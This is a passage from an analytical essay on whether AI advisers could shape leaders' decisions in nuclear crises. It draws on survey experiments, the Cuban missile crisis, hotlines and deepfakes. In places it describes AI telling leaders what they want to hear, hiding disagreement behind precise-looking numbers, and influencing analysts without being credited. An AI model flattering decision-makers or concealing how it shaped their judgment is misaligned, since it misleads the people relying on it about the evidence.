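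Leaders have always had aides who tell them what they want to hear, and a president who replaced such an aide with a chatbot might be no worse off. It would help to know whether AI does this more than people do. The main reason to think AI is different is that its advice can look neutral. When everyone in the room knows that a general favors air strikes, they discount what he says. They may not think to discount a neutral-looking AI assessment that began with the same general's question.

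The HeadTopics summary also describes how an AI could hide disagreement. In 2011 Barack Obama's advisers drew different conclusions from substantially the same intelligence about whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The essay describes a hypothetical AI that combines their views into a 63.7 percent probability. That number would look more precise than the advisers' arguments, but Obama could not have learned from it which sources they trusted, what they had assumed, or how they weighed the risk of a failed raid against the risk of doing nothing.

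A human analyst could average the same estimates on a notepad, so the danger is not unique to AI, but AI makes it easier to average them routinely and to several decimal places. The essay proposes designing AI as a "benevolent antagonist" that gives decision-makers the strongest competing explanations and separates facts from inferences. It also warns that agencies may seem to agree independently when they all use the same models. An antagonistic AI could improve a leader's judgment if the leader read its output. But leaders who dislike contradiction from people may dislike it from software too, and staff choose the tools their boss will tolerate.

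### Casualty numbers, menus of options and overload

Paul Slovic, a psychologist known for his work on how people perceive risk, and Herbert Lin, a security scholar, argue that AI could contribute to a nuclear war even if everything it told a leader were true. Their article, *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, appeared in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in October 2026. Their earlier paper, *The Caveman and the Bomb in the Digital Age*, made a similar case about social media.

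The argument starts from "psychic numbing", in which people's feelings don't keep pace with the number of victims. A leader can read that a strike would kill a million people without grasping what that would mean. Attention is also limited. Saving troops or ending a war is easy to picture and can crowd out everything else, while ruined harvests and mass starvation seem remote.

They illustrate this with a survey experiment on nearly 3,000 American adults. Participants read about a ground war with Iran that the United States could win, and about a nuclear strike on a major city that would end the war sooner with no further American troop deaths. Support for the strike was 31.6 percent among those told it would kill 100,000 civilians, and only four points lower, at 27.6 percent, among those told it would kill 2 million.

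Later the participants saw both strikes side by side. Support for the deadlier one fell to 5.1 percent, but the share who chose either strike rose to 40 percent. That leaves about 35 percent who chose the smaller strike, not much more than the 31.6 percent who had backed it when they saw it alone. Slovic and Lin conclude that the larger death toll made 100,000 deaths look acceptable by comparison, but the results support that only weakly. The overall rise may have come partly from people who had rejected killing 2 million and had not been offered a smaller strike.

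The fall from 27.6 to 5.1 percent is more striking and matters more for AI advisers. Most of the people who would accept the deadlier strike when it was the only nuclear option gave it up once they saw a less deadly one. An AI that helped an aide shorten a list of options could therefore strongly affect the choice without making a false statement or recommending anything. However, the participants were ordinary citizens answering a survey, and they knew nobody would die. A president can also ask what other options are available, and human planners have been shortening the list for presidents since the Carter years.

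Slovic and Lin expect AI to bring more warnings, images and interpretations, faster than people can digest them. Some would be false, some ambiguous and some accurate. In an imagined exercise, an AI correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving. The official who receives the report is uncertain but worried, and sees possible preparations in the movement. The alarm comes from his interpretation, so a better detector would not have prevented it. Lin had raised a related problem in *AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), a talk to the Pugwash organization of scientists, where he asked what being "in the loop" means and linked it to how the president gets his information.

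The argument about overload could also support the skeptics. A president with forty reports on his desk may stop reading and call someone he trusts, in which case none of the reports would carry any weight. His staff can't do that so easily, because somebody has to condense the reports into a page, and the more reports there are, the more tempting it is to let a model do it. Overload might therefore reduce AI's direct influence on a leader while increasing its influence through his staff.

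### The skeptics' reply

Skeptics can accept the adoption figures and still point out that none of them describes a nuclear decision. Officers used Maven to find conventional targets, and Lee used Gemini in an argument about a cabinet meeting. A targeting cell makes the same kind of choice thousands of times and can learn from the results, while a president facing nuclear war makes a choice he has never made before, with his country's survival at stake. He has good reason to slow down and ask people he knows, so habits formed in a targeting cell may not carry over to his decision.

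Messmer describes the difference between peacetime and crisis data as a key challenge in making AI safe for nuclear decision-making. A model that has learned what normal military activity looks like may misread the same activity once both sides are on alert. Officials who understand this could set the model aside when a crisis begins, as the skeptics would expect. But if the dependence argument is right, they would discover the problem when they had nothing to replace the model with.

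De Waal's essay shows how easily a leader who is willing to use AI could get its advice on a war. In March 2026, after the United States had joined Israel in attacking Iran, he asked Claude to write a 2,000-word memo, as if from the national security adviser to the president, on the possible outcomes of such an attack. He limited it to public material from February 26 or earlier. Claude produced the memo in about four minutes. It gave a 10 to 15 percent chance of a rapid political collapse in Iran, a 40 to 50 percent chance of a prolonged regional war, and a 35 to 45 percent chance of a stalemate that strengthened the hardliners. It also predicted that Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz without waiting for the military situation to become clear.

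De Waal checked that all the sources were from before the cutoff, but his request was less free of hindsight, since he wrote it after the war had started. It specified a campaign that opened with the assassination of Iran's supreme leader and asked how Iran might retaliate, so one would expect the memo to dwell on retaliation. An aide who wanted the war could have asked for the case in favor of it. De Waal also asked only once, and models can give quite different advice when someone repeats a question.

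The experiment shows that an aide could have got a competent-looking memo on the war within minutes and for almost nothing, but not whether anyone in the White House asked for one. De Waal says he does not know what Marco Rubio, the national security adviser, told Donald Trump, or whether Trump "took any notice". Advice this easy to get may even count for less, because an aide who can get a memo supporting any position in four minutes has little reason to treat one of them as special.

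The skeptics are right that nobody has documented a case in which AI changed a leader's decision about nuclear weapons, but such influence would be hard to document. In an Anthropic experiment with 50 professional analysts, 77 percent used the AI's arguments to explain their decisions and only 15 percent named it as a source, according to UA.News' *Аналітики у 86% випадків обирали позицію ШІ*. If White House staff behave the same way, a president will seldom be able to tell from the papers he receives where an argument came from, and he could truthfully say afterward that no AI had advised him.

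## Do leaders change their minds on advice during a crisis?

The argument from priors is the skeptics' broadest, because it applies to advice from any source. Historians can therefore test it without AI, since leaders have long received expert advice about their adversaries.

Almost everyone who studies the subject accepts that leaders interpret new information through their existing beliefs. The skeptical case depends on the stronger claim that new information hardly ever changes what leaders do. In the best-documented cases, leaders changed their minds fairly often, though seldom because of an intelligence estimate.

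### How beliefs filter evidence

In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1968) proposed that decision-makers tend to fit new information into the theories they already hold, and that those theories largely determine what they notice. He expected the effect to be stronger when the evidence is ambiguous and when the person is confident in the theory. In one experiment he cites, people looked at playing cards, some of which had the wrong color for their suit. They found these harder to recognize than ordinary cards and sometimes mistook them for ordinary ones at first.

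Evidence about another state's intentions is nearly always ambiguous, and the other state may be trying to deceive. Suppose an AI correctly reports that an enemy has pulled two divisions back from the border. A prime minister who thinks the enemy is aggressive may decide that it is regrouping, while one who thinks it is frightened may see an offer of peace. Both could become more certain of what they already believed about the enemy.

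Jervis doesn't think it is necessarily irrational to fit new evidence to an existing view. Someone with good reason to believe that a government is hostile should be suspicious of its friendly gestures, just as a scientist shouldn't drop a well-supported theory over one odd measurement. This caution occasionally leads to a missed discovery, as in 1795, when the astronomer Lalande failed to follow up observations that might have led him to Neptune. Jervis points out that Winston Churchill was no more open-minded about Nazi Germany than Neville Chamberlain was. Each man fitted events to his own view, and Churchill's happened to be right. Still, Jervis thinks decision-makers err more often by clinging to a view than by giving it up too easily.

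In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, Jervis later tested his ideas on events in European history. These ideas explain how a leader could hear good advice and learn nothing from it, but not how often that happens. They also imply that some advice should get through, especially when the evidence is clear or the leader has no firm theory about the matter.

### Leaders who met their adversaries

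Keren Yarhi-Milo, who warned in 2026 that AI can echo a leader's assumptions, earlier studied how leaders judge whether an adversary wants to expand. For *In the Eye of the Beholder*, a 2013 article that led to her book *Knowing the Adversary*, she reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials. She covered Jimmy Carter's view of the Soviet Union in the late 1970s, Ronald Reagan's in his second term, and British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s.

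She compared three explanations. The first is that leaders judge an adversary by its military strength. The second is that they watch for actions it would be unlikely to take as a bluff, such as withdrawing from a war. The third, her own, is "selective attention": leaders rely on personal theories and vivid impressions, including those from face-to-face meetings, while intelligence agencies rely on what they know best, usually the adversary's weapons. For each case, she checked whether judgments changed when an explanation predicted they would, and what reasons people gave at the time.

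Selective attention fitted the cases best. In 1978 Soviet forces helped Ethiopia drive out a Somali army. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, thought the Soviets had "a larger design in mind", while Secretary of State Cyrus Vance thought they were taking an opportunity. Carter agreed with Vance and kept turning down Brzezinski's requests for a tougher policy. In December 1979 the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, six months after Carter had met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and felt they understood each other. Carter took the invasion partly as a personal betrayal and adopted much of Brzezinski's reasoning. Vance still thought the Soviet motive was mainly defensive.

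Reagan moved in the opposite direction. He regarded the Soviet Union as expansionist until about 1987, and by mid-1988 he was speaking of the Cold War as over. By then Mikhail Gorbachev had accepted an American proposal on intermediate-range missiles, begun to withdraw from Afghanistan and proposed major reforms at home. Reagan also gave a lot of credit to the impression Gorbachev had made on him at their four summits. The national intelligence estimates described Gorbachev's initiatives as tactics until mid-1989, and Yarhi-Milo finds that the estimates had little effect on Reagan or his secretary of state, George Shultz. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger saw the same Soviet concessions and never changed his mind.

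Neville Chamberlain is a cautionary example of a leader who was slow to change his mind. After meeting Adolf Hitler in September 1938, he wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed a man "who could be relied upon when he had given his word". He gave up that belief only after Germany invaded Czechoslovakia the following March.

Skeptics can draw considerable support from Stansfield Turner, who ran the CIA under Carter. He recalled that he always had to allow for the possibility that a president who had met Brezhnev understood him better than the agency did. An AI that inferred Soviet aims from missile counts would have the same problem as Turner's analysts, and would struggle to outweigh the impressions a president had formed at a summit.

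However, the cases do not show that prior beliefs are decisive. Carter, Reagan, Shultz and eventually Chamberlain all revised their picture of the adversary, and only Vance and Weinberger went through years of contrary evidence without doing so. Carter had resisted Brzezinski's advice for nearly two years, but it may have contributed to his change of mind by giving him an explanation he could adopt when the invasion came. In one case, in the winter of 1938–39, intelligence reports that Hitler was considering an attack in the West helped lead most British cabinet ministers to doubt that his aims were limited. Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, said the reports' common tendency made it "impossible to ignore them". Chamberlain did ignore them, and relied instead on his ambassador in Berlin.

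Yarhi-Milo's summary of her findings is milder than the skeptics' version. She told Debenedetti (2016), in *Q&A*, that leaders' intuition "sometimes" has more of an effect than intelligence reports. Her cases also concern an adversary's intentions over several years. In a crisis, a leader may care more about whether a particular submarine has left port, and he can't learn that from a personal impression formed at a summit.

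### Beliefs formed before office

In *Leaders at War* (2011), the political scientist Elizabeth Saunders compares how Dwight Eisenhower, John F. Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson used force abroad. She classifies each man by his views on foreign affairs before he became president, to separate his long-held beliefs from the pressures he faced in office. In a set of reviews also titled *Leaders at War*, Logevall, MacDonald and colleagues (2012) say her main distinction is between leaders who think threats come from how other countries are governed and leaders who look only at those countries' foreign policies.

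Kennedy is Saunders's clearest example of a leader who worried about how other countries were governed. He feared that poverty and authoritarian rule would make weak states vulnerable to communism, and he pursued ambitious reforms in South Vietnam. Eisenhower cared much less about how an anticommunist ally treated its people. When he intervened in Lebanon, he was content with a show of strength to protect American credibility. Saunders does not claim that leaders like Kennedy intervene more often, and they may even hesitate more because they expect an intervention to take more time and money.

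One of the reviewers, Paul MacDonald, thinks leaders' beliefs explain how they intervene better than whether they do. He suspects Eisenhower sent troops to Lebanon and not to Iraq partly because intervening in Lebanon was easier. When Johnson escalated the war in Vietnam in 1965, he faced a different war from Kennedy's because North Vietnam had since sent seven more regiments south. Thomas Schwartz, the only historian among the reviewers, similarly stresses the situation on the ground and domestic politics.

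If MacDonald is right, a president's decisions can depend heavily on facts as well as on his beliefs, and somebody has to report those facts to him. Saunders's findings apply only loosely to a nuclear crisis, because the three presidents she compares were choosing whether to intervene in much weaker countries, and none of those choices was about using nuclear weapons.

### An adviser that leaders already ignore

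The closest thing to a precedent for an AI adviser is strategic intelligence, meaning analysis of broad questions such as what an adversary wants and how it will behave over the coming years. Governments employ experts to produce it, spend heavily on secret sources for it and deliver it to decision-makers, who often disregard it. *The State of Strategic Intelligence*, published by the CIA, says the American government's production and use of it fell to "egregiously low levels" in the decade and a half after the Cold War.

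Bad analysis may be part of the explanation, but good analysis can have little influence too. Presidents and their senior aides form their own assessments by reading cables and newspapers, talking to foreign leaders and arguing with one another, so an analyst's assessment repeats work they have already done. They don't need it if it agrees with theirs, and they usually prefer their own if it doesn't. Shultz clashed repeatedly with Robert Gates of the CIA over Gorbachev and later said he'd had little confidence in the agencies' reports on the Soviet Union.

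In this account, analysts have little influence because their work arrives alongside the policymakers' own assessment. An AI that produced a separate report every morning would probably have little influence for the same reason. But aides who ask a model to explain a foreign leader's speech, or to list what might happen next, are using it to form their own assessment. When they later prefer that assessment to the CIA's, they may be preferring a view that the model helped them reach. The history of intelligence is therefore good evidence that an AI competing with the staff's judgment would carry little weight, but much weaker evidence that the same is true of one the staff use to form that judgment.

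Leaders sometimes manipulate intelligence rather than ignore it. In SMU's *Joshua Rovner on Iraq and the Politics of Intelligence*, the political scientist Joshua Rovner defines politicization as "the manipulation of intelligence to reflect policy preferences". Policymakers may press intelligence chiefs to make an estimate fit a policy, or analysts may slant it toward their own opinions. His book covers the Johnson administration's handling of estimates on Vietnam, Richard Nixon's and Gerald Ford's handling of estimates on the Soviet Union, and the American and British cases before the Iraq war. He says that politicization leads analysts to present patchy information with unrealistic confidence, because officials who want to win an argument have no use for a hedged estimate.

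This evidence doesn't fully support either side. A leader who pressures analysts until they agree with him hasn't changed his mind, so their estimate hasn't influenced him. But he wouldn't pressure them if estimates influenced nobody. He presumably wants one to show to a legislature, an ally or a doubtful cabinet, and it may well change what they let him do. An AI would be easier to politicize in one respect. An analyst can refuse or resign, but an aide who dislikes a model's answer can reword the question until he gets one he prefers, without anyone else knowing he asked more than once.

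### October 1962

A skeptic might cite Kennedy in the Cuban missile crisis as a leader whose existing convictions outweighed his advisers' recommendations. According to Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, almost all of his advisers recommended conventional air strikes on the Soviet positions. The essay attributes Kennedy's restraint to his having seen combat in the Second World War and watched the government bungle the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961.

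President Kennedy secretly recorded many of the meetings during the Cuban missile crisis, so historians don't have to depend on what the participants later said. The best-known insider account, Robert Kennedy's *Thirteen Days*, is unreliable on the meetings, according to a historian of the tapes writing for the History News Network. The recordings are incomplete, since some important discussions took place in rooms without microphones, but they show that the president started the week close to ordering an attack.

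Kennedy learned on Tuesday, October 16, that reconnaissance photographs showed missile sites in Cuba. According to Naftali and Zelikow in *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, when that morning's meeting ended, the Pentagon was to study a quick air strike, possibly followed by an invasion. The State Department was to work out how to act against the missiles without surprising allies in Europe and the Americas and perhaps losing their support. Kennedy told the group that they were certainly going to take out the missiles. That evening Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, raised a possible blockade to keep more weapons from reaching Cuba.

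On Thursday, new photographs showed sites for longer-range missiles, and some advisers took them as a reason for stronger military action. Yet by that night most of the group had come to favor a blockade. Kennedy then recorded a summary in which he noted that opinion had moved away from a first strike.

On Friday Kennedy met the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who wanted an attack. *LeMay and Kennedy argue over Cuban Missile Crisis* recounts that General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, called the blockade too weak and said that refusing to invade would encourage the Soviets to move on Berlin. Kennedy also worried about Berlin but drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that an American attack would give the Soviets "a clear line to take Berlin" and that the NATO allies would blame the United States for losing the city over an island they didn't care about. Neither man persuaded the other.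 The exchange illustrates Jervis's hypothesis well, because each man saw the threat to Berlin as support for the course he already favored.

Accounts differ on what the Chiefs achieved. According to the History News Network, Kennedy met them to tell them his decision, not to consult them. JFK: The Last Speech's *Cuban Missile Crisis October 16, 1962*, a weaker source, claims that their doubts, added to his own, led him to put off deciding and let his advisers keep discussing. On either account, the Chiefs at most delayed his decision. He had settled on the blockade by the weekend, after what WRVO (2012) counts as four days of deliberation, and he announced it on television on Monday, October 22.

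New information explains less of this change than one might expect. The first photographs started the crisis, and nobody in the room could have dismissed them by citing a theory about Soviet intentions. But Thursday's photographs made the threat look larger and more urgent, which should have favored an attack. The main technical objection to an air strike was also not new. General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had said on the first day that a strike would never destroy every missile, and the general in charge of the air strikes repeated the point to Kennedy on Sunday.

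Arguments probably did more than new information to change minds during the Cuban missile crisis. Robert Kennedy and George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, compared a surprise attack on Cuba to Pearl Harbor. Others asked how Moscow would respond and what the allies would think. These arguments gave the advisers reasons to care about facts they already had. They may also have suited what President Kennedy already believed, particularly his distrust of confident military advice after the Bay of Pigs. Recordings cannot show whether an argument persuaded him or supported a view he already leaned toward.

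Kennedy also needed time to change his mind. The public didn't yet know about the missiles in Cuba, so he could spend most of a week thinking before he had to act. If he had needed to choose by Tuesday lunchtime, he would probably have chosen an air strike, because it was the only course anyone had begun to prepare in detail.

Kennedy's aim of getting the missiles out of Cuba did not change between Tuesday and Monday, but his advisers helped change how he pursued it. Their advice carried weight by the definition used in this debate, because without it he might well have ordered the strike.

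The Brookings essay suggests that an AI trained on the doctrine of the time might have recommended an attack. The essay is mainly concerned with an AI that has the power to decide, but the AI could instead have been an adviser. Its recommendation would then have added to LeMay's, which Kennedy had no trouble resisting. A narrower claim from the AI could have done more damage. If the Pentagon had received an AI prediction on Tuesday that a strike would destroy every missile, and Taylor had repeated it to the president as his staff's estimate, that would have removed one of the best arguments against the strike.

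### The same alarm in calm and in crisis

Priors can also be expressed as numbers. Bayes' rule starts from the prior probability that a belief is true and gives its probability after new evidence. The figures here are illustrative and don't describe any real warning system.

Suppose a system detects 99 percent of real attacks, and gives a false alarm 1 percent of the time when there is no attack. If a leader thinks the probability of an attack is *p* before the alarm, then afterward it should be:

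0.99*p* / (0.99*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*))

In a calm period the leader might put *p* at 0.1 percent. In 100,000 such occasions there would be 100 real attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. On the other 99,900 occasions it would give 999 false alarms. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or about 9 percent, would be real.

In a crisis, the leader might put *p* at 20 percent. Then 20,000 of the 100,000 occasions would be real attacks, and the system would detect 19,800 of them. The other 80,000 occasions would produce 800 false alarms, so about 96 percent of the alarms would be real.

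| Probability of attack beforehand | After an alarm | After no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% | 0.001% |
| 20% | 96% | 0.25% |
| 95% | 99.9% | 16% |

The system is no better in the crisis than it was in the calm. In every row the alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 99. But a leader who would send his bombers into the air only if an attack seemed more likely than not would ignore the alarm in the calm period and act on it in the crisis. The same output would carry no weight with him in one month and decide the matter in the next. (For a cheaper step, such as waking the defense secretary, 9 percent might be enough.)

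In the example, a leader's prior determines how much the machine matters, which weakens the skeptical argument in a way that the historical cases can't. Skeptics assume that the more a leader relies on what he already believes, the less a machine can influence him. But an alarm matters least to a leader who is already nearly sure, in either direction, and most to one who is uncertain and frightened, as leaders in a nuclear crisis tend to be. A suspicious leader also needs less evidence from the machine before he acts than a trusting one does. Even a leader who starts at 95 percent should fall to 16 percent if the system stays silent, so near-certainty reduces the effect only of advice that agrees with him.

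A skeptic can fairly answer that leaders don't calculate like this. Yarhi-Milo makes the same point about Bayesian models, noting that some decision-makers don't revise their beliefs at all, even when they have valuable contrary evidence. Weinberger, starting at 95 percent, would have explained the silence as a Soviet trick and stayed there. So the skeptics' argument holds for leaders like Weinberger but not for everyone, and nobody can tell in advance which sort of leader will be in office.

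A system that gives false alarms 1 percent of the time in peacetime may do worse when both sides are moving their forces, the problem Messmer raised about models trained on normal activity. If the rate rose to 10 percent, the alarm in the crisis would justify a belief of only about 71 percent. A leader who still assumed the peacetime rate would be far too sure. He could also count the same evidence twice, because his 20 percent estimate may come from intelligence summaries that an AI drew from the same satellites. In that case, the alarm should raise his belief by less than the formula implies.

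### What beliefs settle and what they leave open

A leader's image of the adversary is hard to change during a crisis. Reagan changed his only after years, four summits and a series of Soviet concessions, and Carter and Chamberlain each changed theirs only after an invasion. A leader's basic aims are similarly stable, as Kennedy's were in the Cuban missile crisis. An AI that told a president he had misjudged his enemy for twenty years, or that he should accept the missiles, would very likely fail to persuade him.

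Advice can more easily change how a leader pursues those aims. Kennedy switched from a strike to a blockade within three days. Advisers influenced him with forecasts of how allies would react, estimates of what an air strike could destroy, and an option that had not been considered that first morning. Staff could ask an AI for any of these. Advice can also change when a leader acts. A warning that missiles will soon be operational can hurry a leader who has already decided to act, and doubt about whether a plan will work can slow him down.

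Saunders's finding that leaders' beliefs shape the form an intervention takes is compatible with this, because the forms she distinguishes differ more in aims than in means. One kind of intervention tries to change how a country is governed, and the other tries to change only what it does abroad. A president whose beliefs rule out remaking another country may still have no strong view on whether to use ships or aircraft.

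It is hardest to judge how much advice matters when a leader has to interpret an ambiguous event. Jervis would expect prior beliefs to matter most there, and they do matter a great deal in the worked example. But a leader can't work out whether a particular radar track is a missile from his belief that the enemy is aggressive. If he has no views of his own about radar tracks, he has to rely on someone else's judgment, and his beliefs then affect how alarming he finds the answer. An AI could therefore have a large effect on how he interprets the event without changing his opinion of the enemy.

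AI may also shape the beliefs a president brings into a crisis. A president in his third year has been reading summaries and forecasts since he took office, and if AI helped write them, some of what skeptics would call his own beliefs may have come from it. Yarhi-Milo's cases suggest that this effect would be small for presidents who form their opinions at summits. It could be larger for a president who has never met the adversary's leader and knows him only through what White House staff have written.

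## Do personal trust and direct channels bypass AI advice?

A leader who can reach an adversary by telephone, letter or private envoy can ask what the adversary wants and make an offer. Skeptics conclude that crises end when people who know or can reach each other strike a bargain, and that an AI's forecast of the other side's behavior would matter little by then.

A direct channel can do things that analysis can't. An analyst might tell a president that the adversary would probably withdraw in return for a secret promise, but somebody has to make the promise, and only the adversary can accept it. A channel can also carry a concession that would badly damage either leader if it became public. And an envoy who looks exhausted and frightened may convince the other side that his government wants a way out. It is harder to establish whether such exchanges have changed the outcome of crises or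 only recorded one both sides had already reached.

### The private offer of October 27, 1962

The best-known exchange took place five days after President Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba. Earlier that day, a Soviet missile had shot down an American spy plane over the island and killed the pilot. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had privately offered to withdraw his missiles if the United States promised not to invade, then publicly demanded that it also remove its Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey.

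That evening Robert Kennedy met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, at the Justice Department. He said Washington needed a commitment by the next day. In return he offered the promise not to invade Cuba, and he said the Jupiters would leave Turkey within four or five months if Moscow kept that part secret. Dobrynin cabled Moscow that Kennedy had spoken of generals eager for a fight and had seemed more upset than Dobrynin had ever seen him.

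Khrushchev accepted the next day. Soviet records suggest that before his colleagues heard Dobrynin's report, he had already told them they would have to retreat. If so, the meeting did not cause the withdrawal, though it improved the terms and gave Khrushchev a reason to hurry. He had his acceptance read on Moscow radio to save time. The channel probably mattered more to President Kennedy, who used it to make an offer about Turkey that he kept from his allies and most of his advisers.

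Even in the skeptics' best case, an adviser helped to write the message. At a small White House meeting shortly before Robert Kennedy saw Dobrynin, Secretary of State Dean Rusk suggested how to word the part about Turkey.

### The hotline in two Middle East wars

Messages between Washington and Moscow moved slowly in 1962, and one long letter from Khrushchev took about half a day to arrive and be translated into English. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line, which opened that August. It was a teletype machine, not the red telephone shown in films. Each side wrote in its own language and the other side translated, which gave leaders time to think and avoided the risks of interpreting speech on the spot.

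Leaders first used the hotline in a crisis during the Six-Day War of June 1967, when they exchanged about twenty messages. On June 8, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, which Israel said it had mistaken for an Egyptian vessel. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading for the area were going to help the ship. This may be the clearest case of the hotline preventing a mistake, because Soviet officers could have seen the aircraft on radar without knowing why they were there, though nobody knows whether they would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

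Two days later the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, warned that Moscow would take "necessary actions, including military" unless Israel stopped its advance in Syria. Llewellyn Thompson, the US ambassador to Moscow, who was in Washington, checked the Russian text to confirm that it contained the word "military". Johnson replied that he was pressing Israel to stop, and moved American warships closer to Syria. The fighting ended that day. By then Israel had taken the Golan Heights, so it is hard to say how much the messages contributed.

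In October 1973, during another Arab-Israeli war, Leonid Brezhnev and Richard Nixon used the hotline to argue over ceasefire violations, but the most dangerous message came through Dobrynin. On the night of October 24, he telephoned Secretary of State Henry Kissinger with a letter in which Brezhnev suggested he might send troops to the region alone if the United States would not join him. Nixon had gone to bed, and Kissinger and a few other officials met without him, raised the alert level of American forces and sent a reply in his name. Brezhnev did not send the troops, but Egypt had also dropped its request for a joint superpower force, which removed much of his justification.

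A message from one leader to another can look like personal contact even when staff wrote it. Nixon's staff wrote the letter that Brezhnev was reading, and if they had used AI to draft it, neither leader would necessarily have known.

### India and Pakistan in May 2025

On May 7, 2025, India attacked targets in Pakistan and Pakistani-held Kashmir in retaliation for the killing of 26 people at Pahalgam the month before. The two nuclear-armed countries fought for four days with aircraft, drones and missiles. Their heads of military operations share a hotline. Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, the Indian head, said he had tried to explain the first strikes to his Pakistani counterpart, who rebuffed him and told him to expect a severe response. On the afternoon of May 10, after India had hit several Pakistani air bases, the Pakistani officer called Ghai, and they agreed to stop firing at 5 p.m.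 Indian time.

The same hotline had achieved nothing three days earlier, so something else must explain the ceasefire, perhaps the damage to the air bases or pressure from Washington. Vice President JD Vance had called India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, and Rubio had spoken to Pakistan's army chief. Trump announced the ceasefire before either country did. Pakistan thanked him, while India insists that the two militaries arranged the ceasefire between themselves. In either case, the two governments seem to have used the hotline call to confirm a decision they had already made.

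The skeptics' account fits this crisis poorly in another way. Neither government has reported a call between Modi and Pakistan's prime minister, and the two leaders had little trust in each other. American officials told reporters that alarming intelligence had prompted Vance to call Modi. So analysts influenced a personal conversation by giving Vance a reason to call, and an AI that helped them interpret the intelligence could have done the same.

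### What leaders learn from meeting each other

The political scientist Nicholas Wheeler argues in *Trusting Enemies* (2018) that leaders of hostile states can come to trust each other through personal contact, and that this trust makes them more likely to recognize a peaceful gesture as sincere. His main example of success is Reagan and Gorbachev. In *Face-to-Face Diplomacy* (2018), Marcus Holmes uses research in neuroscience to argue that people in the same room understand each other's intentions better than they could from a letter, because they pick up on expressions, tone and movement. If Wheeler and Holmes are right, a leader comes home from a summit with evidence that an AI working from documents does not have.

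The main weakness of this research is that leaders also misread each other in person. Chamberlain trusted Hitler after meeting him. George W. Bush said in 2001 that he had looked Vladimir Putin in the eye and found him trustworthy. Kennedy and Khrushchev met in Vienna in June 1961, and many historians think Khrushchev left thinking he could push Kennedy around, which may have encouraged him to send missiles to Cuba. In a 2006 review of experiments, the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that people correctly distinguished lies from truths only 54 percent of the time. Most participants were judging strangers from short recordings, so leaders who meet repeatedly may do better, but heads of government are probably also more skilled at lying than the average volunteer.

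A leader can also trust his counterpart without knowing what the counterpart's army will do. Wheeler discusses India's Atal Bihari Vajpayee and Pakistan's Nawaz Sharif, who met warmly in Lahore in February 1999. Within months India discovered that Pakistani troops had crossed into the Kargil district of Indian-held Kashmir. Sharif later said that his generals had not informed him, which his army chief denied. Accurate reports of troop movements, from people or from an AI, would have helped Vajpayee more that spring than his impression of Sharif.

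Trump and Xi currently rely on personal rapport. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, Trump told Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026 that they would "never have a problem" as long as they were both in charge. Bessent and Rubio, whose departments had just helped write new restrictions on Chinese access to American chips, sat beside him. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected those restrictions to test the goodwill. The friendship may well make each man readier to take the other's call, but it did not stop the American bureaucracy from surprising Beijing that week.

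### When nobody answers

After an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter in April 2001, US officials struggled for hours to reach anyone in Beijing who would discuss it. In February 2023, Beijing refused Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin's request to speak to his Chinese counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. China may have reasons not to answer, since its officials have long suspected that crisis hotlines mainly make it safer for American forces to operate near its coast.

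The United States and China agreed on a presidential telephone link in 1998 and a defense link in 2008. Erin Dumbacher, a nuclear security specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, is therefore a little too simple when she writes in *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (2025) that a hotline exists between Washington and Moscow but not between Washington and Beijing. The trouble with the Chinese links has been getting an answer. A president who cannot get one has to rely on his staff's estimate of what the silence means, including whatever an AI contributed to that estimate.

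### Fakes

Dumbacher's main concern is that fabricated video or audio could persuade a leader that an attack has begun or is about to. She cites two widely shared deepfakes, one from 2022 in which Volodymyr Zelensky told Ukrainians to put down their weapons and one from 2023 in which Vladimir Putin announced a full mobilization. American officials trying to verify an attack may look at foreign news and social media as well as classified data, so a fake could enter their assessment. It could also reach the president on his own phone. Dumbacher notes that Trump sometimes reposts deepfakes, and she suspects that policymakers may believe what they see on their devices over intelligence reports.

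Byman, Gao and colleagues point out in *Deepfakes and International Conflict* (2023) that nearly any actor in a conflict can now produce realistic audio and video of its opponent's leaders. But neither of Dumbacher's examples is known to have fooled a government. Singer claims that fakes have fooled heads of state, and his evidence is that US and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images and spread them online. That doesn't show that they believed the images, let alone made a military decision because of them. One documented case that comes close happened days after the 2025 fighting, when Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, praised his air force in parliament by citing a British newspaper's front page that turned out to be fake. It did little harm because it flattered his side and the shooting had already stopped.

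Impostors have reached presidents by phone during crises. In November 2008, after the terrorist attack on Mumbai, Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, took a threatening call from a man claiming to be India's foreign minister. Pakistan reportedly put its air force on high alert. India said its minister had made no such call. In November 2022, on the night a missile killed two people in Poland, the Polish president, Andrzej Duda, spent several minutes discussing the crisis with a Russian prankster he believed was Emmanuel Macron. Neither impostor is known to have used AI, which could make impersonations far more convincing. According to the Lowy Institute, someone has already used an imitation of US Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice to seek information from his counterparts.

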